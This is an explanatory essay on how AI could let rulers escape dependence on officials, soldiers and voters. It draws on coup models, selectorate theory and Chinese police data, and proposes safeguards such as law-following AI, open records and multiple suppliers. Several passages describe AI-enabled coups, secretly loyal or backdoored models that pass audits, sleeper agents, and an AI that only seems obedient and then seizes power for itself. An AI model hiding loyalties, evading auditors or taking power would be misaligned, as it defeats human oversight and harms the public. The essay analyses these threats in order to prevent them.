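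Officials limit what a ruler can do with formal authority when they refuse to carry out orders, and a ruler could escape that limit by having AI do the work. Their refusal doesn't always protect the weak. Prussian officials, for example, ignored Frederick the Great's decrees against serfdom. Economists and political scientists have several models of how rulers cope with needing other people, and AI changes a different part of each.

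### Ministers who know when to switch sides

Dictators often seem to prefer loyal subordinates to able ones. In 2011, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin offered an explanation, using what the political scientist Scott Gehlbach describes as the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. In their model, a vizier, or chief minister, protects the ruler from enemies. A competent vizier can tell a strong enemy from a weak one, so he knows when he would gain from betraying the ruler.

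Suppose 30 percent of plots against a ruler would succeed if her vizier looked away. Looking away gains him 10 if the plot succeeds and loses him 20 if it fails. A vizier who can't judge the plotters' strength would lose 11 on average by betraying the ruler, so he stays loyal. One who can will betray her whenever the plotters are strong, unless loyalty brings him at least 10 more. A ruler who doesn't want to pay that much might hire someone less perceptive.

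A minister who is good at assessing plots against a ruler can also better judge when to betray her. AI could let the ruler keep a less capable minister and still get good intelligence, if the system assessing the plots can't be bribed and reports only to her. But if the minister sees the assessments first, even a less capable one will know when to switch sides.

### Armies strong enough to take over

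A general can go further than a vizier and take the ruler's place. Any force strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to overthrow it, a problem political scientists call the *guardianship dilemma*. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) uses a simple model to work out when a general would attempt a coup.

The general commands an army of strength s, which is his competence multiplied by the resources the ruler gives him. Her own guards have strength 1, and an outside enemy has strength T. A coup succeeds with probability s/(s + 1). If the general stays loyal or wins the coup, he then has to fight the enemy, and he wins with probability s/(s + T). He gets b for serving the ruler, 1 for ruling himself and 0 if anyone defeats him, and a coup costs him c. He stays loyal if

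T ≥ (s/c) · [s/(s + 1) − b − c].

With s = 4, b = 0.5 and c = 0.1, a coup would succeed 80 percent of the time. The general attempts one if the enemy's strength is below 8. Against a stronger enemy he stays loyal, because he would probably lose the state to that enemy after seizing it.

A strong enemy therefore need not make the army dangerous to the ruler, as long as she knows how strong the enemy is and can set the army's budget to match. If only the general knows, she may prepare for a small threat and lose to a large one, or prepare for a large threat that turns out to be small, in which case he may use the army against her.

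McMahon and Slantchev also doubt that rulers gain by hiring incompetents. In their model, a ruler pays for weapons but not for competence, so she does better to hire the most competent general and give him fewer resources.

AI could give the ruler an independent estimate of the threat, and McMahon and Slantchev find that the dilemma weakens as the ruler's estimate gets closer to the military's. AI could also strengthen her guards. If automated guards had strength 4 instead of 1, a coup in the example would succeed only half the time, and the general would stay loyal whatever the threat.

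But AI could also help a general stage a coup. McMahon and Slantchev note that plotters have to win over or neutralize the units outside the plot, and that this may be especially hard in a very large army. Plotters wouldn't have to persuade automated units that obey anyone with the right credentials. Whether AI makes coups easier or harder therefore depends on whose orders the units follow.

### Supporters who have to be paid

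Selectorate theory covers a wider group. *Political Life Cycles*, by Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, presents a version in which a leader stays in power with the support of a *winning coalition* of W people. The coalition is drawn from the *selectorate*, everyone with at least a nominal say in choosing leaders. The leader can provide public goods such as health care, which benefit everybody, or private goods such as opportunities for graft, which go only to the coalition. An amount g of public goods costs p·g. Private goods worth z to each coalition member cost W·z, so their cost rises as the coalition grows.

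Melnick and colleagues use √g + √z as an example of how supporters value these rewards. With that formula, the cheapest way to keep supporters at a given level of reward is to spend a share W/(W + p) of the money on public goods. If p is 100, a leader with 1,000 essential supporters spends 91 percent on public goods, and one with ten spends 9 percent. The leader with ten also needs only a tenth as much money in total. (This leaves out the threat of revolution, which gives both leaders another reason to provide public goods.)

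AI shrinks the winning coalition (W) if it does the work that made supporters essential. A dictator who no longer needs most of his police can stop paying for their loyalty, and he loses a reason to build clinics that their families would have used. But in a democracy, voters belong to the winning coalition because of elections, whether or not anyone needs their labor. AI would shrink that coalition only if elections stopped deciding who governs.

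In the model, the coalition also decides whether to suppress a public rebellion and keep the leader, suppress it and replace the leader, or let it succeed. Automated police could take that decision away from the coalition.

Leaders also need time to learn which supporters to trust, because everyone around them tries to please them. Kim Jong-un removed his powerful uncle about a year after consolidating his hold on North Korea. Melnick and colleagues find that leaders provide fewer public goods and freedoms the longer they are in power, partly because they have replaced the supporters they distrust. AI that reads supporters' messages might let a leader finish replacing them sooner.

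### An order that needs fifty people

Suppose an unlawful order, such as one to cancel an election, needs the cooperation of 50 people, and each has a 5 percent chance of refusing. If they decide independently and a single refusal stops the order, its chance of success is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent. If AI agents that always obey replace 40 of them, the chance rises to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, even though each of the remaining ten people is as likely to refuse as before.

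In practice, few orders fail because one person refuses, and one officer's refusal can give others courage. Suppose the ruler can work around up to five refusals. If people still decided independently, about 96 percent of orders would succeed. But if each person who refuses persuades two colleagues who would otherwise have obeyed, two initial refusals become six, which is enough to stop the order, and only 28 percent of orders succeed.

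Copies of one AI model are likely to behave alike, so if they receive the same order in the same words, they will usually all comply or all refuse. The table shows the order's chance of success under different assumptions about the AI.

| Who carries out the order | All 50 are essential | Up to five can refuse, but refusals spread among people |
|---|---|---|
| 50 people | 8% | 28% |
| 10 people and 40 AI agents that always obey | 60% | 91% |
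| 10 people and 40 copies of a model that refuses 5% of the time | 57% | 87% |
| 10 people and 40 copies of a model that refuses half the time | 30% | 46% |

Even a model that refuses half of all unlawful orders restrains a ruler less than 50 mostly obedient officials do. A ruler with private access to the model can also test an order beforehand, then change the wording or the training until the model complies. Asking 50 officials beforehand whether they would help cancel an election is dangerous, because one of them may talk.

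The remaining people may also become more obedient. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a threat model of how civilians could lose control of a state that relies on AI, draws on coup research for the point that visible signs of control and expected support influence whether military units comply. If the sight of 40 AI agents already at work cut each person's chance of refusing from 5 to 2 percent, an order that needed every remaining person to comply would succeed 82 percent of the time. People who see only part of the plan may not know there is anything to refuse.

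Some orders are so dangerous that people in other countries also have an interest in whether someone can refuse them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that human control was necessary to avoid a worldwide nuclear war, and raises the question of whether military AI can leave room for human disobedience. It suggests that each country might benefit from insisting that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons.

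### Coups with few accomplices

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is a report from Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI. It considers AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computer systems. The report argues that such AI could let a handful of people, or even one, seize power in an established democracy, and it gives three reasons.

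AI can be *singularly loyal*, meaning that it obeys one leader or a small group. In one scenario, a government buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival. The head of state argues that the robots should obey the commander in chief, and the military is in a hurry. Engineers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which takes priority when they conflict. The robots will then carry out some illegal orders, even though nobody intended to build an army for a coup.

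AI could also have *secret loyalties*. The chief executive of an AI company might replace most employees with obedient AI systems, then order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would build the same loyalty into the next, until a military deployed one of them. Officers would test and approve the system, believing they were in command. To demonstrate that this is possible, researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they can act on them.

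A secret loyalty would have to survive a lot of scrutiny. If auditors had an even chance of finding it in each generation, it would have only about a 6 percent chance of lasting through four. The plan becomes much more plausible if the auditors rely on AI systems that are themselves secretly loyal, or if the company is so far ahead that outsiders can't understand what they are auditing.

A few people could have exclusive access to the most capable AI systems. They could use these to hack into other people's military robots, or to design weapons without employing engineers who might expose them. They might not need to control a whole army, since some past coups succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening. Their advantage would shrink if rivals had similarly capable AI.

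*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that an automated army could be turned against its ruler. Foreign enemies could take it over through a cyberattack, and people at the companies that built it could use a hidden backdoor. A ruler who has dismissed the soldiers would then have nobody left to refuse the intruder's orders.

Nobody has staged such a coup, and the argument assumes machines that can replace soldiers in large numbers. It doesn't depend on developers learning to make AI reliably do what they want. Forethought notes that if they do learn this, they could make AI serve one person. If they don't, an AI that only seems obedient might help a leader seize power and then take it for itself.

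Singular loyalty seems the most likely of the three, because it needs no secret plan and no large technical lead. A president only has to ask for AI that carries out presidential orders, a request many voters would think reasonable.

### Losing leverage without a coup

Power could also concentrate without anyone breaking the law. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that states serve people's interests partly because they need people. Even a totalitarian state has to staff its security services, and the threat of an uprising or a coup discourages the worst abuses. As AI takes over the work, that reason to serve people weakens, whatever rulers intend.

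Rulers need people's cooperation partly because they tax people's work. Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens are less engaged in politics when the state doesn't tax them, and that a state with its own wealth can use it to keep elites and the military loyal. Suppose a government gets 70 percent of its revenue from taxing people's work. A strike that halves all work costs it 35 percent of its revenue. If AI companies pay 90 percent of the taxes and the rest comes from people's work, the same strike costs it 5 percent.

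Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, applies the same reasoning to public education and welfare. He argues that elites supported both partly because they needed workers and soldiers, and would have less reason to fund either once AI and robots did that work. He presents this as a possible extreme outcome, not a forecast.

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the work on coups, described how this might look in the United States in a 2026 interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours. In her scenario, elections continue, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates, increasingly with the help of AI systems that favor the companies running them. Most people have no jobs, so they vote for whoever offers the best state payments. They are getting richer and don't object. A few people decide on foreign policy, investment and much of what the public reads.

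Hadshar expects wealth to matter more than it does today because AI makes it easier to turn money into work. A billionaire who wants 100,000 people to do something has to find, persuade and organize them, and some will dislike the project. With AI, the billionaire could buy more computing power and run more copies of an AI instead. Hadshar also worries that rapid change and deliberate efforts to confuse the public will make it hard for people to see what is happening. She would expect only moderate concentration of power if AI never advanced beyond its current level.

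In Hadshar's account, voters and legislators lose real authority but keep the formal authority that someone would seize in a coup. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* describes a similar outcome inside government, where officials still sign off on policies but AI infrastructure determines which ones they can choose. It treats this as probably more plausible than a coup, because nobody has to organize a coup for it to happen.

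Hadshar's scenario is also harder to test than a coup, which happens at an identifiable time, because it is continuous with things that already happen, such as companies lobbying and parties favoring rich donors. Someone who thinks it has begun and someone who thinks politics is much as usual could both see the same election as confirming their view. More informative evidence would be how often governments still do things that most voters want and large AI companies oppose.

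### What facial recognition did for China's police

Some of the best evidence on AI and autocratic control comes from China's local police. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined records of local unrest since the early 2010s with data on government contracts for facial-recognition AI. They found that police bought more of it in the quarter after unrest. A one-standard-deviation increase in unrest raised purchases by about 0.2 standard deviations. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

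The AI's effect on unrest was harder to measure, because the places with the most unrest bought the most AI. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which makes protests more likely on some days than others. In places with one standard deviation more police AI, weather that favored protests had about a quarter less effect. Where police had both AI and cameras, that effect fell by at least half. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by other government offices.

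Unlike the weather, police departments' past AI purchases were not random, so places with more AI may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The estimate of a quarter is also imprecise, and two of its four versions are not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Beraja and colleagues do not think AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

These results concern the state's control over citizens, not a ruler's control over officials. Slower hiring is consistent with AI letting rulers manage with fewer people. But the study has no data on whether officers refused fewer orders, and it does not show whether Beijing, the local police chief or the desk officer who reads the matches gained real authority. The chief may now depend on the desk officer as a new intermediary. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*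 points out that social control in China still depends on a dense network of people, including neighborhood committees and local party officials.

Democracies use some of the same tools. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) links AI systems already in use to features of authoritarian rule. Its examples include China's IJOP, which combines data from many sources to predict who might cause trouble, and SlimmeCheck, which comes from a country the paper classifies as a liberal democracy. The comparison helps identify risky designs, though it doesn't measure how much power anyone gained from them.

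Protests in Iran in January 2026 showed how much a regime with AI can still depend on people. The government had installed AI street cameras to catch women who broke its dress code. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) reports that many women defied the cameras, and that millions of people later protested across all 31 provinces. The regime survived through extreme violence that may have killed more than 30,000 people. For that it needed men willing to shoot, some of whom came from foreign militias.

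### Would rulers depend on technicians instead?

A ruler who replaces soldiers with machines still needs people to build, update and repair the machines, so power might pass from generals to engineers. The Pentagon needed months to remove Claude after the president ordered it to.

Engineers could gain real authority, but the ruler would have fewer of them to win over. Suppose three technicians replace the 50 people in the earlier example, and any one of them can stop the order. If each has a 5 percent chance of refusing, the order succeeds 86 percent of the time. To restrain the ruler as much as the 50 people did, each technician would have to refuse about 57 percent of the time. The ruler can also pay three people extremely well or watch them constantly.

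The guardianship dilemma would remain, since a technician who can secretly change the army's instructions is as dangerous to the ruler as a general. This danger would hardly protect the public, because a technician who overthrew the ruler would take over the same concentrated power.

Suppliers that can sell elsewhere are in a stronger position than individual technicians, but a government can threaten them or make them rich. A supplier that owes its growth to the police has little reason to refuse them. Beraja and colleagues found that companies in China that won their first police contract in an area with recent unrest were producing about 49 percent more software two years later. These companies also became three times as likely to start exporting.

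*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because strong states rely on virtues such as loyalty and sacrifice, which AI can only simulate. A ruler can't inspire an AI agent or frighten it with prison.

But the ruler needs obedience, not sincere loyalty. Courtiers fake loyalty too, and Melnick and colleagues note that supporters do what they think will please the leader. The ruler's concern is whether the AI will obey in a situation it has never encountered, such as a real order to fire on a crowd. Testing can't fully settle that, so a cautious ruler might keep some human troops. A less cautious ruler might rely on the AI alone, and the public would suffer much of the harm from that mistake.

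### Bad data and rare dissidents

AI needs data about people, but people hide what they think from a repressive state. The more a state represses people, the less useful information its data contain. Eddie Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*.

Even with good data, a system can flag far more innocent people than real threats, because serious opponents are rare. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that is 99 percent accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It finds nearly all ten, but also flags about 10,000 innocent people. If the police pursue everyone flagged, they waste time and create new enemies. If they raise the threshold for suspicion, they flag fewer innocent people but miss more of the ten. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "autocrat's calibration dilemma" and argue that better AI cannot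 remove it.

Some errors will remain, but their number matters. If the system were 99.99 percent accurate, it would flag about 100 innocent people, and a police force could investigate them all. Reviewing 10,000 cases is also less of an obstacle if AI agents can read every file overnight. People's ability to adapt is a more lasting difficulty. They switch to coded language, leave their phones at home or hold up blank sheets of paper, as Chinese protesters did in 2022, and older data then become a poor guide.

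Autocracies may also be able to get around the shortage of data. According to Journal of Democracy's *Eddie Yang* page, Yang argued in 2023 that they can collect valuable data from democracies, while democracies end up using data that repression has distorted. Foreign data might help a system understand language or recognize faces, but it would probably be little help in identifying who in Henan is planning a protest.

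More importantly, this objection concerns finding opponents among the public, while the argument about refusal concerns whether anyone will carry out an order. Rulers with an army of obedient machines don't need to predict who will protest, because they can deploy it once protesters are in the street. Poor data therefore weaken the case that AI will give rulers perfect surveillance much more than the case that it will free them from needing soldiers.

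### Officials with AI of their own

Officials will use AI too, and not always as their superiors intend. During the pandemic, China gave people color-coded health statuses that determined whether they could travel. In 2022, customers of failing rural banks in Henan planned to protest, and local officials reportedly turned the customers' codes red to stop them. The central government wanted the codes to control disease, but local officials could change them, which gave those officials more power over residents. The central government shared the blame when the story came out.

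Local officials also influence what the central government learns. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe officials underreporting incidents when Beijing wants stability and exaggerating threats when it wants vigilance, much as Chinese cities once misreported air pollution. An official with a good language model can write a more convincing report, and can also check whether an order is legal before carrying it out. In these cases AI strengthens the official, and a ruler could end up knowing less despite having more data.

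Officials' own AI helps them resist orders only while the ruler needs them to carry those orders out. A police captain with an excellent AI adviser can resist an order to arrest a journalist. If the ministry sends the order straight to automated police, the captain can still learn from the adviser that it is illegal, but refusing won't stop the arrest. Officials' access to AI is therefore a good reason to expect that partial automation won't strengthen the center everywhere, but a weaker reason to expect this once AI can do the whole job.

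### Will institutions adapt in time?

Laws, courts and public opinion can respond as well. Forethought expects pressure to make AI follow the law, especially in the military and government, where many people will be watching. Hardly anyone wants an extreme concentration of power, so one might expect those who would lose from it to band together and stop it.

Hadshar replies that they may not understand what is happening soon enough, and that AI may by then have replaced many of the government employees who would have objected. A civil servant who sees a secret order can tell a journalist or a judge, but an AI agent in the same job may have no way to report the order unless somebody has built one in, and may carry it out unless it has been trained to refuse.

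Carvalho notes that industrial countries built welfare states to head off revolution, so institutions did adapt to an enormous technological change. But at the time, governments had reason to fear workers, and armies and factories still needed them. If AI removes those pressures, institutions may not adapt in the same way.

The order in which a government automates its work therefore matters. If it automates tax processing first, the police can still refuse an unlawful order, whereas tax officials who object after the police have been automated have much less chance of stopping anyone. Rules that limit automated policing are also easier to pass while the government still relies on human police, because it can't yet ignore the vote and use machines instead.

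## Arrangements that keep control over AI divided

If a legislature acts while the government still depends on people, it has several ways to prevent a small group from controlling AI. Some proposals help a superior take back a decision from an AI agent, while others help outsiders stop the superior.

### Acting first, with a price for overruling

Aghion and Tirole describe a compromise between keeping a decision and delegating it, which they call contingent delegation. The subordinate acts without asking, and the superior may overrule him afterward at a cost. For example, a country can let its president decide but allow the legislature to impeach.

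Suppose a subordinate has started a project that is worth nothing to his superior. Switching to her own favorite would bring her 10 in a minor matter and 100 in a major one. If she loses c = 50 by reversing a project, she leaves the minor ones alone and reverses the major ones, so she keeps real authority where she has the most at stake. He still has more initiative than if he needed approval for everything, because his minor choices stand.

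Suppose a retail chain lets an AI agent mark down old coats. A manager can correct a wrong price with about $20 worth of her time, so she will reverse almost any mistake she notices. The agent also signs a ten-year lease on a new store, which would cost $400,000 to exit. If the lease will lose the chain $250,000, head office does best to keep it. The agent has in effect made a final decision, although head office still has the right to overrule it.

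A high c at least encourages a human subordinate to take initiative. An AI agent presumably works just as hard however often people overrule it, so head office has little reason to accept a high c and should try to lower it. For example, it could pay landlords $10,000 per lease for the right to cancel within 30 days. This would cost $200,000 over 20 leases, and avoiding a single mistake would save at least that much.

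Overruling an AI can also become harder without anyone intending it, for example when the caseworkers who could take the work back have left. Speed can also make mistakes more expensive to reverse. If an AI agent changes 5,000 prices overnight and a manager has to restore each one separately at $20 apiece, the correction costs $100,000. Reversible delegation doesn't work for a missile strike, which nobody can undo, so the only protection is to require approval beforehand.

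### Why more overseers may check less

Having several people oversee the same AI system is one way to divide control, but Aghion and Tirole show that several superiors can intervene less than one. In their model, equal partners share the benefit of a good decision, and only one of them needs to be informed. Each partner who investigates does all the work of that investigation but gets only part of the benefit, and may hope that somebody else will look.

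The table uses the payoffs from the earlier worked example, with congruence of 0.6 and an investigation cost parameter of 2 for each superior.

| Number of superiors | Chance that each is informed | Chance that at least one is informed | Agent's real authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% | 0.51 |
| 2 | 12% | 22% | 0.61 |
| 5 | 4% | 20% | 0.64 |

An agent with five superiors gets his way more often than an agent with one, because they scrutinize him less. A human agent also works harder, which partly makes up for the lost scrutiny, but an AI agent probably wouldn't. The person operating an AI system would also get their way more often with several overseers. For example, if five city council committees may each audit the benefits office's software, the analyst who sets its cut-offs could have more real authority than under a single auditor.

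The result depends on how the effort of investigating grows with the amount of checking. When it grows quadratically, as here, scrutiny falls. But if each overseer can easily check a fifth of the cases and no more, three who choose cases independently will cover 49 percent between them. A council could get a similar effect by assigning each committee its own share of the files, so that nobody can leave the work to the others.

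It also matters whether the overseers want the same thing. Aghion and Tirole suggest that superiors with conflicting goals may have more reason to inform themselves, and that one of them is more likely to use a veto. If they have to decide together, though, a subordinate may be able to play them off against each other. A veto for the opposition party is therefore probably a better check than a joint committee of the mayor's allies. But vetoes cause delay and lost work. If three overseers can each veto a decision, and each independently blocks 5 percent of good decisions by mistake, about 14 percent of good decisions are blocked.

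### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Oversight can also be part of the AI agent itself. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in high-stakes roles, above all in government, should obey their principals only within the law. It contrasts them with "AI henchmen", which break the law for a principal whenever they expect to get away with it. The proposal would protect the real authority of legislatures and courts. It would also restore some of the restraint that a ruler escapes by using AI to replace officials who might refuse unlawful orders.

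In one example, a prisoner will lose his eyesight unless he takes a medicine every day. The warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine, as punishment for a disrespectful remark. The prisoner could sue a human warden under federal civil rights law, and the state would probably pay the damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, he could not sue it, because that law applies only to a "person". He could not sue the medical staff either, because they acted on a forged note, and some states are almost immune from lawsuits. Because he would have nobody to sue, it is much more important that the AI agent refuses to forge the note.

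O'Keefe and colleagues want governments to test whether an AI agent follows the law before deploying it in sensitive roles. They also suggest that courts could cancel orders issued by lawless agents, and that AI chips could be restricted to running certified agents. They are less sure what to require of private companies.

Keeping AI agents out of government altogether would probably be unwise. Citizens would miss out on better services, officials may need AI to supervise other AI, and foreign rivals might use AI agents anyway.

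Law-following agents would be somewhat slower, because they would have to consider whether an action is legal. If an agent handles 10,000 cases a month and refers 1 percent of them to lawyers, who spend an hour on each, the referrals take up less than one full-time job. If a more cautious agent refers 10 percent, the office needs about six lawyers.

An AI agent can also apply the law too strictly. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, point out that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic rules. Software that automatically applied every privacy rule could enforce some of them more strictly than legislators ever expected.

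The law also has gaps. Forethought notes that training a secret loyalty into a model may not be illegal, so it would need a separate ban. Many of the steps toward taking power, such as lobbying, look like ordinary politics, and an AI agent that sees one request at a time may not recognize the plan. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that legislators did not write existing laws with the small decisions of billions of AI agents in mind. An agent that faithfully follows the law will also help a ruler take more power if the ruler can change the law first.

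### Who decides what the AI refuses

If AI agents do most of a government's work, whoever writes the rules for when they refuse can stop almost anything the government does. This could be the supplier that trains the agents, the ministry that writes their instructions, or the court whose rulings they follow. The rules can't be neutral. The workshop's participants asked, for example, whether an agent should follow a statute's wording or its purpose. Judges disagree on this question, but copies of one model would probably all give the same answer.

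O'Keefe and colleagues prefer the law to a company's own values for guiding AI agents, partly because elected legislators write it and courts can settle disputes about it. An agent could refuse to do anything it expects a court would find illegal, as long as it ignores the chance of bribing the judge or getting a pardon. But many rules that bind a president never reach a court. The president also has some authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether an agent could lawfully reject those interpretations.

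They also worry that a single judge's ruling could change the behavior of every government agent overnight. They suggest sending such disputes to a panel of judges picked at random from around the country.

A power to refuse is narrower than a power to command, though the objection is right that refusal rules move authority. Someone who controls only the refusals can stop the police from raiding a newspaper but can't order a raid. That is still a lot of power, as the Pentagon complained when Anthropic kept two restrictions on Claude. This power is safer if the rules are public, if the people who write them are not the people who train the model, and if outsiders test the result. Safety also requires independent courts, because a law-following army may do whatever a ruler wants if the ruler can dismiss the judges.

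### Opening the records

Opponents of a mayor or a president can't object to a change in an AI system's instructions if they never hear of it. Forethought therefore wants AI developers to share what their systems can do, who uses them and for what, how much computing power goes to each use, and what behavior they trained into them. Each developer would give this information to government officials, legislators from every major party, independent auditors and many of its own employees. The public would get versions with sensitive details removed. Forethought also suggests that AI systems alert several outside parties if anyone asks for help with a coup.

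In the benefits office, such a record might list every change to the software's instructions and cut-offs. If the analyst lowered the risk score at which payments are held back, an opposition council member could see the change the next morning and ask why another 500 households were waiting for their money.

Open records can expose trade secrets or military plans, and a company may worry that its logs will be used as evidence in a lawsuit. Records are also only as reliable as the people who keep them, as China's air-pollution figures showed, so auditors need enough access to check that an AI developer's records are accurate and its redactions justified.

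Even accurate records may be reviewed too late to prevent harm. Forethought points out that reviewing logs afterward works mainly against someone who needs many harmful answers from a model. In an army, one harmful answer could be enough. Shared records therefore protect better against a slow takeover of a benefits system than against a sudden coup.

### Buying from several suppliers

Forethought also recommends that armed forces buy AI from several companies, so that no company can take over the whole force through a hidden loyalty in its systems. If each of three suppliers independently has a 5 percent chance of delivering systems with a hidden loyalty, the chance that all three do is one in 8,000.

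Buying from three suppliers raises the chance that at least one part of the army is disloyal to 14 percent. Having several suppliers helps only if the rest of the army could stop that part, which isn't certain. The army also has to test three systems and get them to work together.

The three companies may also be less independent than they seem. If they all build their products with AI from the same developer, a hidden loyalty in that developer's models could reach all three products, and the chance that they all fail together goes back up to 5 percent. A government therefore needs to know what its suppliers rely on.

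Having several AI suppliers protects the government from any one of them, but the public still needs protection from the government, because a ruler whose supplier refuses an unlawful use can switch to one that will allow it. If a legislature wants refusals to restrain the government, it has to require them from every supplier.

### Keeping people in some posts

A legislature can also reserve certain jobs for people, even if AI could do them. Forethought tentatively suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, which would leave the human army to deal with any human insurrection. For other uses, it proposes two ways to prevent one person from commanding too many weapons. Each officer could control a small group, so that a general would have to go through human subordinates. Or a large group could act together, but only if several people approved the order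 first, perhaps with a court able to veto it.

Such rules protect the real authority of the people who might refuse, but they add to the wage bill and slow decisions. Employing 50 officials at $100,000 each costs $5 million a year, and much of what the public gets for that money is the officials' ability to refuse, which it hopes they will never need to use. An army that waits for several signatures may also lose to one that doesn't, so generals will press for exceptions.

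The reserved posts are worth keeping only if the people in them can do more than rubber-stamp decisions and are free to refuse. Aghion and Tirole argue that contracts or the law should protect employees from having to carry out policies they find offensive, such as covering up a scandal or polluting a river. A ruler can also fill the posts with loyalists, which is easier when there are only a few.

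Forethought also wants autonomous weapons to have a remote off-switch that works even if the AI misbehaves. This is a useful last resort, but whoever holds the switch can disarm the country, so the same question of who has control applies to the switch.

### Protecting insiders who speak up

Employees of AI companies may be the first to notice that someone is misusing a powerful model. California's *Senate Bill No. 53*, which the governor approved on September 29, 2025, gives some of them legal protection.

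The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains how the law protects employees who report problems at AI companies. Any employee of a company that trains the most powerful models may report a violation of the law to the authorities, including a misleading statement about safety or a failure to report a serious incident. Employees responsible for managing the risk of such incidents may also report a catastrophic danger when no law has been broken. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and inform the board every quarter. Employees can sue if the company retaliates against them for reporting.

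The protection has large gaps. A danger counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and it must come about in one of a few listed ways. The list includes cyberattacks that an AI carries out on its own but not those that a person orders. So an engineer who discovered that the chief executive was training a secret loyalty into a model might have to show that this broke some law, perhaps because the company had made false statements about its safeguards.

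Late amendments weakened the bill. They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Winshell (2025) also described the narrower eligibility in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Excluding contractors matters because AI companies often hire them to test models for dangers. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. A lawsuit by the employee is probably a stronger deterrent.

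Insider protection also becomes less effective if a company replaces most of its engineers with AI agents, because fewer people will be there to notice problems. The law does nothing to prevent companies from replacing them.

### What governments had adopted by late 2026

SB 53 is binding, and so are several laws that California's governor signed in September 2026. According to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), employers may no longer rely on AI alone to discipline or dismiss someone. Doctors and other licensed providers may use their own judgment when AI advises on patient care, and lawyers may not hand over core legal work entirely to AI. Other new laws reserve entire jobs for people. According to Merchant's *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (2026), administrators may not replace California State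 University faculty with AI, and public school employees and contractors must be human.

SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", contains the rule on dismissals. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) said before the signing that no other American state had such a ban. When an employer relies mainly on an automated system, a person must corroborate its output. The employer must then tell the worker that it used the system and, if asked, describe the data behind the decision. This gives workers information they can challenge, though a busy manager could corroborate a dismissal without properly checking it.

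These laws do more for workers and patients than for the balance of power in government. They reserve teaching posts for people but not police posts, and teachers seldom have to carry out a ruler's unlawful orders. The laws also do not create a general duty for government to have a person review AI decisions about citizens. O'Keefe and colleagues and Forethought propose law-following AI, split command over autonomous weapons, and military purchasing from several AI developers, but these proposals do not bind any government.

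The United States and China have made declarations about human control of military AI. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's account of the talks said that AI should stay "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). But the agreement on military decisions appeared in no written statement (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, November 2026), and neither side had explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

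"Involved" could mean very little, since people were involved in the American strikes planned with Maven's help. A binding version would have to specify what the person must know and how long they have to decide, and each country would need some way to check that the other was complying. This would be harder than counting missile launchers, because inspectors can't easily tell whether an officer thought about a strike before approving it. According to Axios, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents after a summit in September, which gives the two governments somewhere to discuss this.
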